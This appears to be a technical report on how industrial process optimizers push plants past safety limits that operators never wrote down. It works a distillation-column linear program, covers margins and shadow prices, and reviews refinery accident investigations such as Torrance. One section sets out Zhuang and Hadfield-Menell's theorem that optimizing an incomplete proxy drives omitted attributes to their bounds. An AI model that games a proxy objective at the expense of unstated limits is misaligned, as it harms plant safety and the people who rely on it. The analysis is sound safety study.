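# How industrial process optimizers handle safety constraints that operators never wrote down

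## How an industrial optimizer works and what operators leave unwritten

An industrial process optimizer is software that sets or recommends a plant's operating conditions, such as flows, temperatures or production schedules, to maximize an objective (usually profit) within a list of limits. Refineries and chemical plants have run such software since the 1970s. Operators also respect some limits that are missing from the optimizer's model. This report calls these unwritten constraints, whether or not anyone could state them.

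Constraints tend to get left out at the start of a project, when someone has to turn conversations into a mathematical model. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who build optimization models. Their clients' first descriptions of a problem were often vague or even contradictory, and the necessary knowledge was spread across several groups of experts. Only one of the 15 gave manufacturing as a field, so the finding describes optimization modeling in general. For chemical plants, *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (2025) reports that detailed operating constraints are often unavailable. It uses a language model to propose bounds from general process knowledge, which will not include the quirks of a particular unit.

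### The control layers of a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. A reboiler at the bottom, usually heated by steam, sends vapour up through a stack of trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, and part of that liquid, the reflux, runs back down over the trays. The lighter component collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. More steam and reflux make the products purer but use more energy. Above a certain vapour flow, the liquid can no longer drain down the trays, so the column floods and the separation fails. The usual warning is a rising pressure difference between the bottom and top of the column. *Switching off*, an article by the control consultant Boder, lists this pressure difference among the limits a controller may include.

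Several layers of control sit on top of this equipment. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes four, starting with field devices such as sensors and valves. Above them are the basic loops, known as PID loops after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in their formula. Each compares one measurement with a target, the setpoint, and moves one valve. One loop holds the liquid level at the base of the column, another the pressure, and another the steam flow. In the scheme in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003), this layer acts about every second.

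Model predictive control (MPC) comes next and acts about every minute. Engineers divide its variables into manipulated variables, which the controller moves (here the steam and reflux flows), and controlled variables, which it must keep within limits (the top temperature, the product purities, the pressure difference). At each step, the controller uses a model of the column to predict what will happen and calculate a sequence of moves. It sends only the first move to the plant, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Single loops work poorly here because changing one flow affects several controlled variables. Extra steam, for example, changes the purity at both ends of the column.

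An economic optimizer sits above MPC and works by the hour for one unit, or by the day for a whole plant. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, writes its usual objective as a cost to minimize:

J = p_F F − p_P P + p_Q Q

Here F is the feed, P the product and Q the energy, each multiplied by its price. The optimizer sends its solution to the layer below as setpoints. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond four to ten times faster than the one above, so that it settles before new setpoints arrive.

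Skogestad notes that industrial plants usually lack the top layer, and the *Supervisory control* lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) add that manual control is still common. In plants without that layer, a person or MPC does the economic reasoning. Almost all the commercial MPC products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed around 2000 ran a small optimization at every control cycle, so an MPC controller is often an optimizer itself.

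Engineers can use reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control policy by trial or from data, at several of these levels. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that tune PID loops, choose setpoints for an MPC controller underneath, or run batch processes from start to finish. A policy can also control valves directly. At a butadiene column belonging to ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. A policy trained on a simulator has adjusted them for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa.

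Language models are a newer candidate for the supervisory level. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model propose purity targets for a simulated column every five minutes and had MPC carry them out. The combination beat MPC alone at reaching a new target away from the column's usual operating point, but it was far worse at holding the column steady against disturbances, with about ten times the accumulated error.

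Safety interlocks are separate from all these layers. An interlock is a fixed rule that closes the steam valve or shuts the unit down when a chosen measurement passes a trip value, whatever the controllers are doing. At ENEOS, the engineers confined the learned policy to rule-based limits and left the existing alarms and interlocks active. Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology there, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

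### The optimization problem, with hard and soft limits

Whatever the method, the task has the same general form:

maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m

The vector x holds the settings the optimizer may choose, and f(x) is the profit they bring. Each gᵢ is one limit, rearranged so that a negative value means the plant is within it. If the pressure difference across the column must stay below 30 millibar, then g(x) = ΔP(x) − 30, where ΔP(x) comes from a model. The optimizer picks the most profitable settings that satisfy all m limits. A limit missing from the list has no effect on the answer, and the most profitable point usually lies at some limit.

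A toy problem in *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) shows how one missing constraint can lead an optimizer to an impossible plan. A manufacturer chooses how many motors (x) and machines (y) to make, and every machine needs one motor. The model maximizes 2x + 5y subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4, in whole numbers. Its best solution is three machines and no motors, worth 15, because someone forgot to include x ≥ y. With that constraint, the best plan is two of each, worth 14.

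A limit can be hard, which excludes every setting beyond it, or soft, which allows violations but penalizes them. To make a limit soft, the engineer adds a slack variable s ≥ 0, loosens the limit to g(x) ≤ s, and subtracts a penalty from the objective that grows with s. The MPC products in Qin and Badgwell's survey all had hard limits on manipulated variables, such as a valve's position, which cannot go beyond 100 percent open. Several also had soft limits on controlled variables, such as temperature. A large disturbance can push a temperature over its limit whatever the controller does, and if every limit is hard, the optimization problem then has no solution.

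"Soft" therefore describes how the controller treats a limit in its calculation. A temperature above which the product decomposes may well be a soft limit in the controller and still be just as dangerous to exceed. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) stresses that many quality and safety requirements in chemical engineering must hold strictly. For such limits, Skogestad advises a back-off, a margin the controller keeps from the limit so that ordinary variation does not push the process past it. With a limit of 30 millibar, the target might be 27. Bloor and colleagues give a probabilistic version of the requirement, in which the plant must stay inside its permitted set with probability at least 1 − δ at each time step. Setting δ to zero makes the requirement strict.

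### Why limits go missing

Bouscary and colleagues blame missing constraints on tacit knowledge, which experts have but do not fully articulate. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), guidance from a company that sells software for developing materials and chemicals, reports that much of this knowledge is in notebooks and much is in the working memory of people who discard bad ideas before anyone tries them. Ideas discarded this way leave no trace in the plant's data. But "tacit" covers several different situations.

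Operators leave some limits unwritten because they seem too obvious to mention. For example, a large electric motor heats up each time it starts, so every operator knows to leave a pause between starts. If nobody thought to give a scheduler this rule, it could order six starts in one afternoon as it follows hourly electricity prices.

Operators know other limits only by feel. An operator may cut back the steam when the level at the base of the column begins to swing in a way that, in their experience, comes before flooding. They have no threshold to report, because the judgement rests on the shape of a trend on a screen and perhaps a change in the sound of the equipment.

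Other limits apply in only one operating mode. A cold column has to warm up slowly so that its metal parts expand together. The limit on its heating rate matters only for a few hours after each shutdown, and a model fitted to months of steady running does not include it.

Habits are harder to judge. Suppose each shift keeps a certain steam valve less than 80 percent open because the shift before did. The pipe behind it may once have vibrated. If a fitter has since braced the pipe, the habit only costs money, but if nobody has, the limit may still be needed. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026), a paper on timber lorries, traces such rules to evolving practices, local knowledge and outside conditions such as the weather. It counts a rule as an implicit constraint only if planners apply it systematically before a plan goes out, which excludes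 their reactions to one-off disruptions. The same test is useful in a control room, where one unusual move during a disruption is weak evidence of a rule.

Other unwritten limits involve things no sensor measures. In a column that distils crude oil, water that condenses near the top can take up acid and corrode the metal, so operators keep the top warm enough to prevent condensation, even though the control screen doesn't show corrosion. Faulty sensors also create unwritten limits. Qin and Badgwell found that the MPC products of their time generally did not detect a sensor that drifted while staying within its normal range. An operator who knows that a thermometer reads three degrees low will stay three degrees further from an upper limit, but the optimizer will use the uncorrected reading.

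Operators respect the last group of limits without knowing they exist, because they have never run the plant near them and so never needed a rule. For instance, at low vapour flow, liquid drips through the holes in a column's trays, a fault called weeping, and a crew that has always run at full rate may never have seen it. *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) describes how a plant can come to need such rules. A plant that maximized throughput because it could sell everything it made now runs at lower rates and tries to minimize costs. Its best operating point moves to a different set of limits, which the people who commissioned the controller probably did not consider.

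An optimizer can go beyond operators' rules of thumb by moving the plant in new ways, as well as by running it at new operating points. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the ENEOS staff say that a person cannot work the two valves on their column at the same time, but the learned policy can. During the first 35 days, operators called several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves did no harm, but nobody could have had a rule of thumb about them, so interviewing operators beforehand would not have produced one.

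### Missing limits, wrong models and preferences

An optimizer can also break a limit that is on its list. Suppose the list includes the 30-millibar limit, but the model underestimates how strongly steam raises the pressure difference. The optimizer predicts 28 millibars and the plant reaches 33. Boder treats this as a separate fault from a missing key constraint, and the two need different repairs. Engineers can detect a wrong model because its predictions differ from the measurements, and they can correct it with new tests on the plant. A missing constraint may not produce any such discrepancy.

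Bloor and colleagues write the plant's next state as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t), where u is the control action, d stands for disturbances and uncertain parameters, and f now describes the plant's behaviour rather than the profit. They distinguish uncertainty about d from the deeper uncertainty about whether f has the right form. Both concern how the plant behaves. A missing constraint is instead an error in the set of permitted states, and it would remain even if f were perfect.

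A limit with the wrong number falls between these cases. *OptArgus* (2026), a system of language-model agents that checks optimization models against their written problem descriptions, distinguishes missing constraints from those that are too weak or too strong. It must first separate hard requirements from soft preferences.

The distinction between a preference and a hard limit matters for safety. In a delivery example from Bouscary and colleagues, a company dislikes routes above a certain length but accepts them when the saving is large enough, so the model should penalize long routes rather than prohibit them. If an engineer enters that preference as a hard limit, the company loses some money. The opposite mistake is worse, because the optimizer will cross a safety limit entered as a mild penalty whenever the profit from doing so exceeds the penalty.

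Operators' behaviour alone often doesn't show whether they are enforcing an unwritten limit or pursuing a different goal. An operator who narrows the range in which the controller may move the steam flow (a clamp) may be protecting the reboiler or avoiding extra work, and the number on the screen is the same in both cases. Similarly, in the motor problem, a planner who corrects the answer to two motors and two machines might be enforcing x ≥ y. But if a machine were worth 3 instead of 5, two of each would be the best plan under the original constraints.

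### What interlocks leave uncovered

Interlocks shut the plant down to prevent the events their designers chose to guard against, but they trip only at extreme values, and operators normally stay well inside those values by habit. If the crew keeps the pressure difference below 30 millibar and the interlock trips at 45, nothing automatic intervenes between the two. An optimizer that was never given the 30-millibar limit can keep the plant in that range for weeks.

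A second difficulty is that many real limits apply to combinations of variables, while each interlock may monitor only one. For example, steam flow and feed flow might each trip an interlock at 100 on their own scales, while experienced operators never let the two add up to more than 160. If both are at 90, the total is 180, which the operators would not accept, but neither interlock trips. Engineers can build an interlock on the sum, but only once somebody has told them that the sum matters.

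Trips also miss slow damage, because they act on the value at one moment, while corrosion, fouling and metal fatigue depend on how long and how often a plant runs in a certain condition. A furnace tube that runs slightly too hot for a year may wear out early without ever reaching its trip temperature. An optimizer that raises and lowers the steam flow every few minutes can wear out a valve or fatigue a weld, even if the flow always stays within its range.

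Looking ahead helps with some of this. In Rosenthal's simulated column, a program copied the column's state before accepting each new target, ran the copy forward by 30 minutes, and blocked the target if the copy violated any of nine constraints. It could stop a move whose effects would appear only later, which a simple trip cannot do. The nine constraints cover product purity, liquid inventories, physically possible compositions and flows, and the working range of the valves. They do not cover corrosion or fouling, which take far longer than half an hour to show.

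## Why optimization pushes a plant against limits nobody stated

A small model of a distillation column shows why an optimizer tends to cross a limit that its model lacks. The column takes in feed at a rate F and steam at a rate S, in arbitrary units. Each unit of feed earns 10 and each unit of steam costs 4, so the profit is 10F − 4S. The engineers wrote down three limits:

- F ≤ 100, because the feed pump can deliver no more
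- S ≤ 30, because the boiler can supply no more
- S ≥ 0.2F, because with less steam the product is not pure enough

Operators keep F + 3S at or below 150 because the column floods above that, but nobody told the engineers about this fourth limit. The crew normally runs at F = 90 and S = 19, which puts F + 3S at 147 and earns a profit of 824.

### Why the best point is a corner

Because the profit and all the limits are linear, this problem is a linear program. On a graph, the written limits enclose a four-sided region of allowed settings, with corners at (0, 0), (0, 30), (100, 30) and (100, 20), where the first coordinate is the feed. When the allowed region is bounded, as it is here, at least one corner is optimal. If a linear profit rises in some direction, it keeps rising at the same rate until the settings reach a limit. Moving along that limit usually raises the profit further, until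 a second limit meets the first at a corner. If the profit is constant along an edge, every point on that edge, including its corners, is equally good.

The same reasoning explains how the optimizer gets from the operators' settings to its own. With steam fixed at 19, each extra unit of feed adds 10 to the profit until the plant reaches the purity limit at F = 95. Beyond that point, each extra unit of feed needs 0.2 units more steam to meet the purity limit, so it adds only 9.2 to the profit. The pump limit prevents any further increase at F = 100 and S = 20, where the profit is 920. The path crosses the flooding limit at F = 93, but the model doesn't include that limit, so the calculated profit keeps rising at the same rate.

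| Operating point | Feed F | Steam S | F + 3S | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' usual settings | 90 | 19 | 147 | 824 |
| Best settings that keep the operators' margin | 91.875 | 18.375 | 147 | 845.25 |
| Best settings within the flooding limit | 93.75 | 18.75 | 150 | 862.5 |
| Optimizer's choice without the flooding limit | 100 | 20 | 160 | 920 |

The optimizer appears to beat the operators by 96. Of that, 21.25 comes from running with no spare steam, which brings the column no closer to flooding. Another 17.25 comes from using up the operators' three-unit margin, and the remaining 57.5 comes from breaking the limit.

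The plant would never earn the 920, because the formula 10F − 4S assumes that the column still separates its feed, which it wouldn't do once flooded. Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025) explains that one kind of flooding reinforces itself, because fast vapour carries droplets up the column and the extra liquid leaves less room for the vapour, which then speeds up further.

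Real optimizers have many more variables, and with n variables, a corner is a point where at least n limits meet. *Making Advanced Process Control Practical* (2013), published by the control system supplier Emerson, describes an MPC controller on a natural gas liquefaction unit with 5 manipulated variables and 28 constraint variables. A linear program that chose settings for all five would place the plant on at least five limits at once. People who adjust one flow at a time rarely hold a plant at such a point, so its history may not show what happens there. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012) quotes the systems integrator Richard McCormick, who uses advanced control to push a process "against its multiple constraints simultaneously and continuously".

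Nikandrov (2007) notes that the economic layer in industrial MPC is usually either a linear or a quadratic program. A quadratic profit can peak in the middle of the allowed region, but profit is often still increasing at the edge. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, defines an active constraint as one that the plant should keep at its limiting value for the best steady operation. He writes that tracking these constraints is usually the most important part of running a plant economically.

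Control schemes that solve no optimization problem can also push a plant against its limits. Skogestad describes a separator that splits the flow from a well into gas and liquid. To maximize production, an operator can set the requested opening of the feed valve to infinity. Simple logic elements then cut the flow back to whichever of seven constraints it reaches first. One is a minimum well pressure of 170 bar, because a lower pressure may damage the reservoir. If the designer had left that constraint out, the valve would keep opening until the flow reached another constraint, such as the top speed of a compressor.

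### What a Lagrange multiplier measures

The Lagrange multiplier of a limit is the profit the plant would gain if that limit were one unit looser. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, use the economists' name for it, a shadow price. At the optimum, the multipliers λᵢ satisfy two conditions:

∇f = Σ λᵢ ∇gᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

λᵢ gᵢ = 0 for every i

Here ∇f is the direction in which profit rises fastest, and ∇gᵢ is the direction that leads most directly across limit i. The first condition means the limits exactly balance the pull towards more profit. The second means a limit with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

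With the flooding limit in the model, the active constraints on the column are flooding (multiplier λ₁) and purity (multiplier λ₂). The first condition gives one equation for feed and one for steam:

10 = λ₁ + 0.2λ₂

−4 = 3λ₁ − λ₂

The solution is λ₁ = 5.75 and λ₂ = 21.25. If the flooding limit were 151 instead of 150, the best profit would rise by 5.75, from 862.5 to 868.25. Without the limit, the optimizer exceeds 150 by 10 units, and 10 × 5.75 gives the 57.5 in the table. The match is exact because the same two constraints stay active from 150 to 160. When each further relaxation brings a smaller gain, this calculation overstates the profit from a violation.

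Leaving a limit out has the same effect as fixing its multiplier at zero, so the optimizer incurs no penalty for crossing it. In a linear program, if loosening a limit would raise the maximum profit, an optimizer that lacks the limit will always break it, because every solution that maximizes profit without the limit violates it.

Leaving out the flooding limit also distorts the other multipliers. One more unit of pump capacity appears to be worth 9.2, but it is worth nothing once the flooding limit is included, because the pump limit is then inactive.

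### How steadier control uses up the margin

A controller can also take a plant past an unwritten limit by holding a variable steadier. The back-off from a written limit only has to cover the variable's ordinary fluctuations, so when better control reduces them, engineers can move the setpoint closer to the limit without causing more violations. Boder compares this with setting a car's cruise control to 69 mph on a 70 mph motorway.

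Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, examine the formulas companies use to predict the profit from such a shift. These formulas commonly allow the variable to exceed its limit 5 percent of the time. If the variation follows a normal distribution, this means keeping the variable's average 1.645 standard deviations inside the limit. Muske and Finegan point out that the sources recommending 5 percent for one of these formulas don't justify it.

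Suppose a temperature has a written upper limit of 100 degrees, and operators know that trouble starts at 98. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the setpoint is 100 − 1.645 × 2, or about 96.7, and the temperature is above 98 about 26 percent of the time. If a new controller cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, the setpoint moves up to about 99.2, and the temperature is above 98 about 99 percent of the time. It exceeds the written limit 5 percent of the time in both cases, so a report on written limits would show no change. In general, if the unwritten limit lies d below the written one and the standard deviation is σ, then

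share of time above the unwritten limit = Φ(d/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As σ shrinks, the share approaches 100 percent.

Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control* warns that real variation is never normally distributed and that control is typically harder close to a limit, so the exact percentages are only illustrative. The effect does not depend on a normal distribution, however. By Cantelli's inequality, the temperature would be above 98 at least 84 percent of the time for any distribution with the new average and standard deviation.

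Whether this does harm depends on the kind of damage that occurs above 98 degrees. One reading in a thousand would exceed about 102.9 degrees under the old controller and about 100.7 under the new one. The steadier new controller is therefore safer if the danger comes from short peaks, but much worse if it comes from slow corrosion, which builds up with the hours spent above 98.

Muske and Finegan measured such a shift on a real column, which had to produce ethanol of at least 74 percent purity by weight. While people adjusted a flow ratio by hand, the purity averaged 79.82 percent with a standard deviation of 2.495, and 4.2 percent of samples fell below the limit. Under the improved control system, the average dropped to 74.54 and the standard deviation to 0.263, with 4.3 percent of samples below the limit. The data cover only 240 minutes before the change and 90 minutes after it, but the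 shift is large. If another unit had an unstated need for ethanol above 76 percent, that need would have been met most of the time before the change and almost never afterwards. The improved system also held the pressure difference across the column slightly below the value at which the column floods, which was possible because the system's designers knew that value.

Steadier control of one variable can allow a wider range for another. In an illustration from Control Global, steadier pressure lets a column run at a higher average pressure without exceeding the equipment's limit. A column at higher pressure can carry more vapour before it floods, so the vapour rate can also rise, by about 25 percent. That figure is best treated as illustrative, because the square-root relation in the article would give only about 4 percent at the pressures quoted. If the trays started to vibrate at high vapour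 flow and nobody had written that down, the column could now reach that flow while its pressure stayed in range.

Operators keep extra distance from limits, and practitioners often treat that margin as lost profit. In Hebert's article, McCormick says that MPC removes the operator's "safety cushion", which varies with experience and keeps the process away from its real constraints. Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips* lists the margin that operators add after an incident, or because they lack process knowledge, as a neglected opportunity for profit. Some of that margin is surely waste, but margin added after an incident may be the only evidence of an unwritten limit, and a calculation based on written limits cannot distinguish it from waste.

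Keeping a margin on purpose also costs money. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), a paper on continuous antibody production, recommends a margin because unmeasured disturbances and model errors make some violations inevitable, but finds that it keeps the process far from its economic optimum. Dirza and Skogestad (2024) likewise note that a back-off causes an economic loss. For a small margin, the loss is roughly its width times the multiplier. In the column example, a margin of three units at 5.75 each costs 17.25, a strong incentive to shrink it if nobody can explain what it is for.

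### A theorem about objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about incomplete objectives. They describe the state of the world by L attributes that people care about. In a plant, these might include profit, product quality and the remaining life of the equipment. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better. True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each one.
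- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so giving up some of one attribute always makes room for more of another.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The optimizer maximizes a fixed proxy objective that is continuous and strictly increasing but depends on only J < L of the attributes, and it eventually gets as close to the highest feasible value as possible.

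Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were above its lower bound, the optimizer could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would improve the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The final state need not be bad, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either infeasible or worse than u. Then, for any u, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee does not hold for every proxy.

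The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which summarizes the reviewers' opinions, was positive overall but recorded concerns about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Neth raises two more specific objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The first is that lower bounds on the variables can keep proxy optimization from causing a loss. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, neither x nor y can go below zero, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so utility is about 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4. The second objection is that compactness rules out every utility function with a floor, although proxies can fail even when utility has one.

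A plant's valves open no further than 100 percent and its pumps have maximum rates, so the claim that utility can fall without limit does not apply. The worst possible loss is finite, though it may include the destruction of the unit.

The assumption that one attribute can always be traded for another holds only over part of the plant's range. In the column example, suppose profit is the proxy and the distance to flooding, 150 − (F + 3S), is the omitted attribute. From the best settings that keep the operators' margin, each unit reduction in this distance raises profit by 5.75 until the distance reaches −10, where the pump limit prevents further gains. The written limits allow a distance as low as −40, at F = 100 and S = 30, but going there would only waste steam. The column therefore floods, but the first theorem's conclusion that the omitted attribute ends at its lower bound is false in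 this case.

Increasing a safety margin helps less as the margin grows. Once a column is operating well clear of flooding, moving it further away adds almost no benefit, but close to the limit a small change can ruin the separation.

The assumption of complete optimization, however, suits a plant well, because a computer solves a small linear program almost at once and a control system can then move a column to the solution within hours. Neth notes that the theorems concern the long run and give no rate of convergence, which matters in many settings but less here.

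Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature be above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than today's state. Most operating crews would agree that the distance to flooding meets this condition. But the column example needs a weaker condition, because the optimizer stops well before that distance reaches its minimum. The plant is harmed if the written limits stop the optimizer only after it has passed the unwritten limit.

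Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an optimizer can produce real gains if it holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. On the column, this means keeping F + 3S at 147, which gives the safe gain of 21.25. Neth replies that holding an attribute constant is difficult or impossible if nobody can measure it. F + 3S is easy to measure on this column, but someone would first have to know that it matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, which works only if the optimizer changes things slowly compared with the time people need to react.

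### When leaving out a limit does no harm

Omitting a limit is harmless if the plant would stay within it anyway, and a different, written limit may keep it there. If the column's pump could deliver only 90 units, the optimizer would choose F = 90 and S = 18, which puts F + 3S at 144, below the omitted limit of 150. Any pump limit up to 93.75 would also keep the plant within that limit.

The objective may also push the plant away from the missing limit. An unwritten rule against using more than 25 units of steam would not matter here, because steam costs money and the optimizer uses only 20. Or profit may peak inside the allowed region. If selling more product lowered its price so that profit was highest at F = 80 and S = 16, F + 3S would be 128 and the optimizer would not push the plant near flooding.

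In all these cases the flooding limit would have a multiplier of zero if someone added it to the model. According to lecture notes from Queen's University, a zero multiplier does not show why a constraint is inactive. The constraint may be irrelevant to the problem, or another constraint may be keeping the solution within it. The difference matters because the other constraint can disappear, and the solution may then cross the flooding limit.

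With the pump limit at 90, the column is safe only under present conditions. If the feed became harder to separate and needed 0.25 units of steam per unit instead of 0.2, the optimizer would raise S to 22.5. F + 3S would then be 157.5, and the column would flood. If customers paid enough for extra purity to make more steam profitable, the optimizer would raise S to 30, and F + 3S would reach 180. *Active Constraint Regions for Economically Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns* maps this kind of switching between active and inactive constraints as disturbances vary. With up to 30 units of steam available, the pump limit would have to be 60 or lower for the written limits to rule out flooding at any prices and with any feed.

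Companies can also remove a shield themselves. McCormick recommends recording how often MPC runs into the same constraint, because this helps justify equipment upgrades. On a column with a 90-unit pump, the optimizer would always run at the pump limit, and extra capacity would be worth 9.2 per unit according to the model. A company that bought a 100-unit pump on that evidence would expect another 92 in profit. The most it could safely gain is 34.5, and the optimizer would flood the column because its model still lacks the flooding limit.

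## What accident investigations show about unwritten operating limits

Accident investigators can read control-room data and internal emails and question the people involved, so their reports describe missing limits in unusual detail. The accidents at Torrance (2015), Longford (1998), Richmond (2012) and Texas City (2005) are evidence that plants run with important limits missing. They can't show how often optimizers cause accidents, because people, not optimizers, made the decisions that investigators criticized. They also can't show how often a missing limit does no harm, because nobody investigates a plant where nothing went wrong. Any account of what an optimizer would have done in these plants is a thought experiment based on the limits that were in writing at the time.

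### Torrance: a standby mode without limits

The refinery in Torrance, California, which ExxonMobil then owned, makes gasoline in a fluid catalytic cracker. This unit breaks heavy oil into lighter molecules with a hot powdered catalyst. The powder circulates between a reactor, where it meets the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns off the coke that builds up on it. A distillation column, called the main column, separates the products. Exhaust gas from the regenerator drives a turbine called the expander and then passes through an electrostatic precipitator, which collects leftover catalyst dust on charged plates. The plates spark in normal operation, so oil vapour must never reach them.

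The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how vapour reached the precipitator. On February 16, 2015, the expander on the refinery's catalytic cracker vibrated past its limit, and the control system put the cracker into a standby mode that ExxonMobil called Safe Park. The system stopped the feed and the air blower, closed the valves between the reactor and the regenerator, and injected steam into the reactor. Hydrocarbons remained in the main column, and the precipitator was still on.

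Two barriers should then have kept the hydrocarbons away from the sparks. Catalyst should have piled up on the closed slide valve below the reactor and plugged it, and the steam should have kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the main column, so that nothing could flow back. But six years of abrasion had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve, and the catalyst leaked through within minutes.

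After four failed attempts to restart the expander, managers decided to open it. They could not isolate the equipment the way refinery rules normally required for this job, but in 2012 the refinery had approved an exception, called a Variance, for the same work. One manager took the old Variance to five others individually for approval. None of them checked whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012.

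On Wednesday morning, workers found steam escaping from a joint they had opened, which meant the slide valve was leaking. A manager wrote in that morning's meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work continued, and a supervisor ordered less steam so that the workers could reach the joint safely. The reactor's pressure fell below the main column's, and hydrocarbons flowed back through the worn valve. Gas alarms worn by several workers went off at about 8:40, and the precipitator exploded at 8:48.

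Four contractors had minor injuries. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around tanks that contained hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, and the CSB (2017) reported an estimated cost to California drivers of $2.4 billion.

The Variance did contain a limit: at least 2,000 pounds of steam per hour. What the unit needed, however, was a pressure difference:

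p_reactor − p_column > 0

The steam flow needed for this depends on how much steam leaks through the valve and on the pressure in the column, and both had changed since 2012.

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam to the reactor's inlet pipe (pounds per hour) | about 6,500 | about 7,500 |
| Catalyst plug on the slide valve | in place | missing |
| Main column pressure (psi above atmospheric) | roughly 4 | about 8.5 |
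| Hydrocarbons on the air side | none | enough to explode |

The crew used slightly more steam through this pipe than in 2012. Counting the other inlets, the reactor was receiving about 18,000 pounds per hour, nine times the written minimum. This was still too little because a heat exchanger was leaking light oil into the column and raising its pressure. The CSB concedes that a typical hazard analysis could have missed the leak, but argues that ExxonMobil should have directly measured the pressure difference between the reactor and the column.

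Several people knew part of the missing limit. The engineers who discussed the Variance in 2012 agreed that the job needed two barriers, a closed valve and the catalyst on top of it, but the finished document required only the closed valve and did not mention the catalyst. Nobody had calculated the figure of 2,000. An operator told the CSB about asking a supervisor, "Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?" The supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

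Steam costs money, so an optimizer minimizing the cost of Safe Park within the written limits would have cut the steam flow to 2,000 pounds per hour, far below any flow the crew tried. The refinery's gas detectors would not have stopped it, because they measured carbon monoxide. Engineers had installed them on the assumption that any hydrocarbons flowing toward the precipitator would have partly burned in the regenerator. In Safe Park the regenerator is too cool for that, so the hydrocarbons arrived without carbon monoxide.

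An optimizer that scheduled maintenance could have made a related mistake. ExxonMobil's reviewers recognized that the slide valve would erode, but they listed only a financial consequence because they considered only normal operation. A scheduler using that entry would postpone the repair whenever the extra production was worth more than the expected loss. The refinery ran the valve for more than six years, although its predictions assumed four to five years between overhauls.

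The CSB made ten recommendations, and by March 2023 it had closed all of them, nine as acceptably carried out. The CSB closed the other, on the siting of precipitators at ExxonMobil's US refineries, as no longer applicable, because ExxonMobil had sold Torrance and no longer ran any such units in the country. Two of the changes bear directly on unwritten limits:

- ExxonMobil now requires a mixed team to discuss any proposed exception to its rules. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) lists an hourly operations representative among the people who should take part. The CSB accepted this on the basis of revised documents, which cannot show whether a supervisor would now act on an operator's doubt.
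- The refinery's new owner wrote a Safe Park procedure and made the precipitator switch off whenever the main air blower stops, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2018). The new trip does not have to detect hydrocarbons, so it covers the case that the analysers missed. It may not remove the danger at once, since industry references cited in the CSB's investigation indicate that ignition sources can remain for hours after a shutdown.

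ExxonMobil also had to strengthen its standby procedures at its other US refineries, and the CSB accepted that work in January 2021.

### Longford: a limit that operators had not learned

A conversation with the right operator might have exposed the problem at Torrance, but probably not at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia. The plant used oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas, and hot oil also warmed some of its equipment. *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia* (Kenney, Boult and Pitblado) describes how liquid that had condensed from the gas entered the oil stream on September 25, 1998. More of the stream evaporated than usual, which cooled it. Pumps then failed, and the oil stopped flowing for more than three hours.

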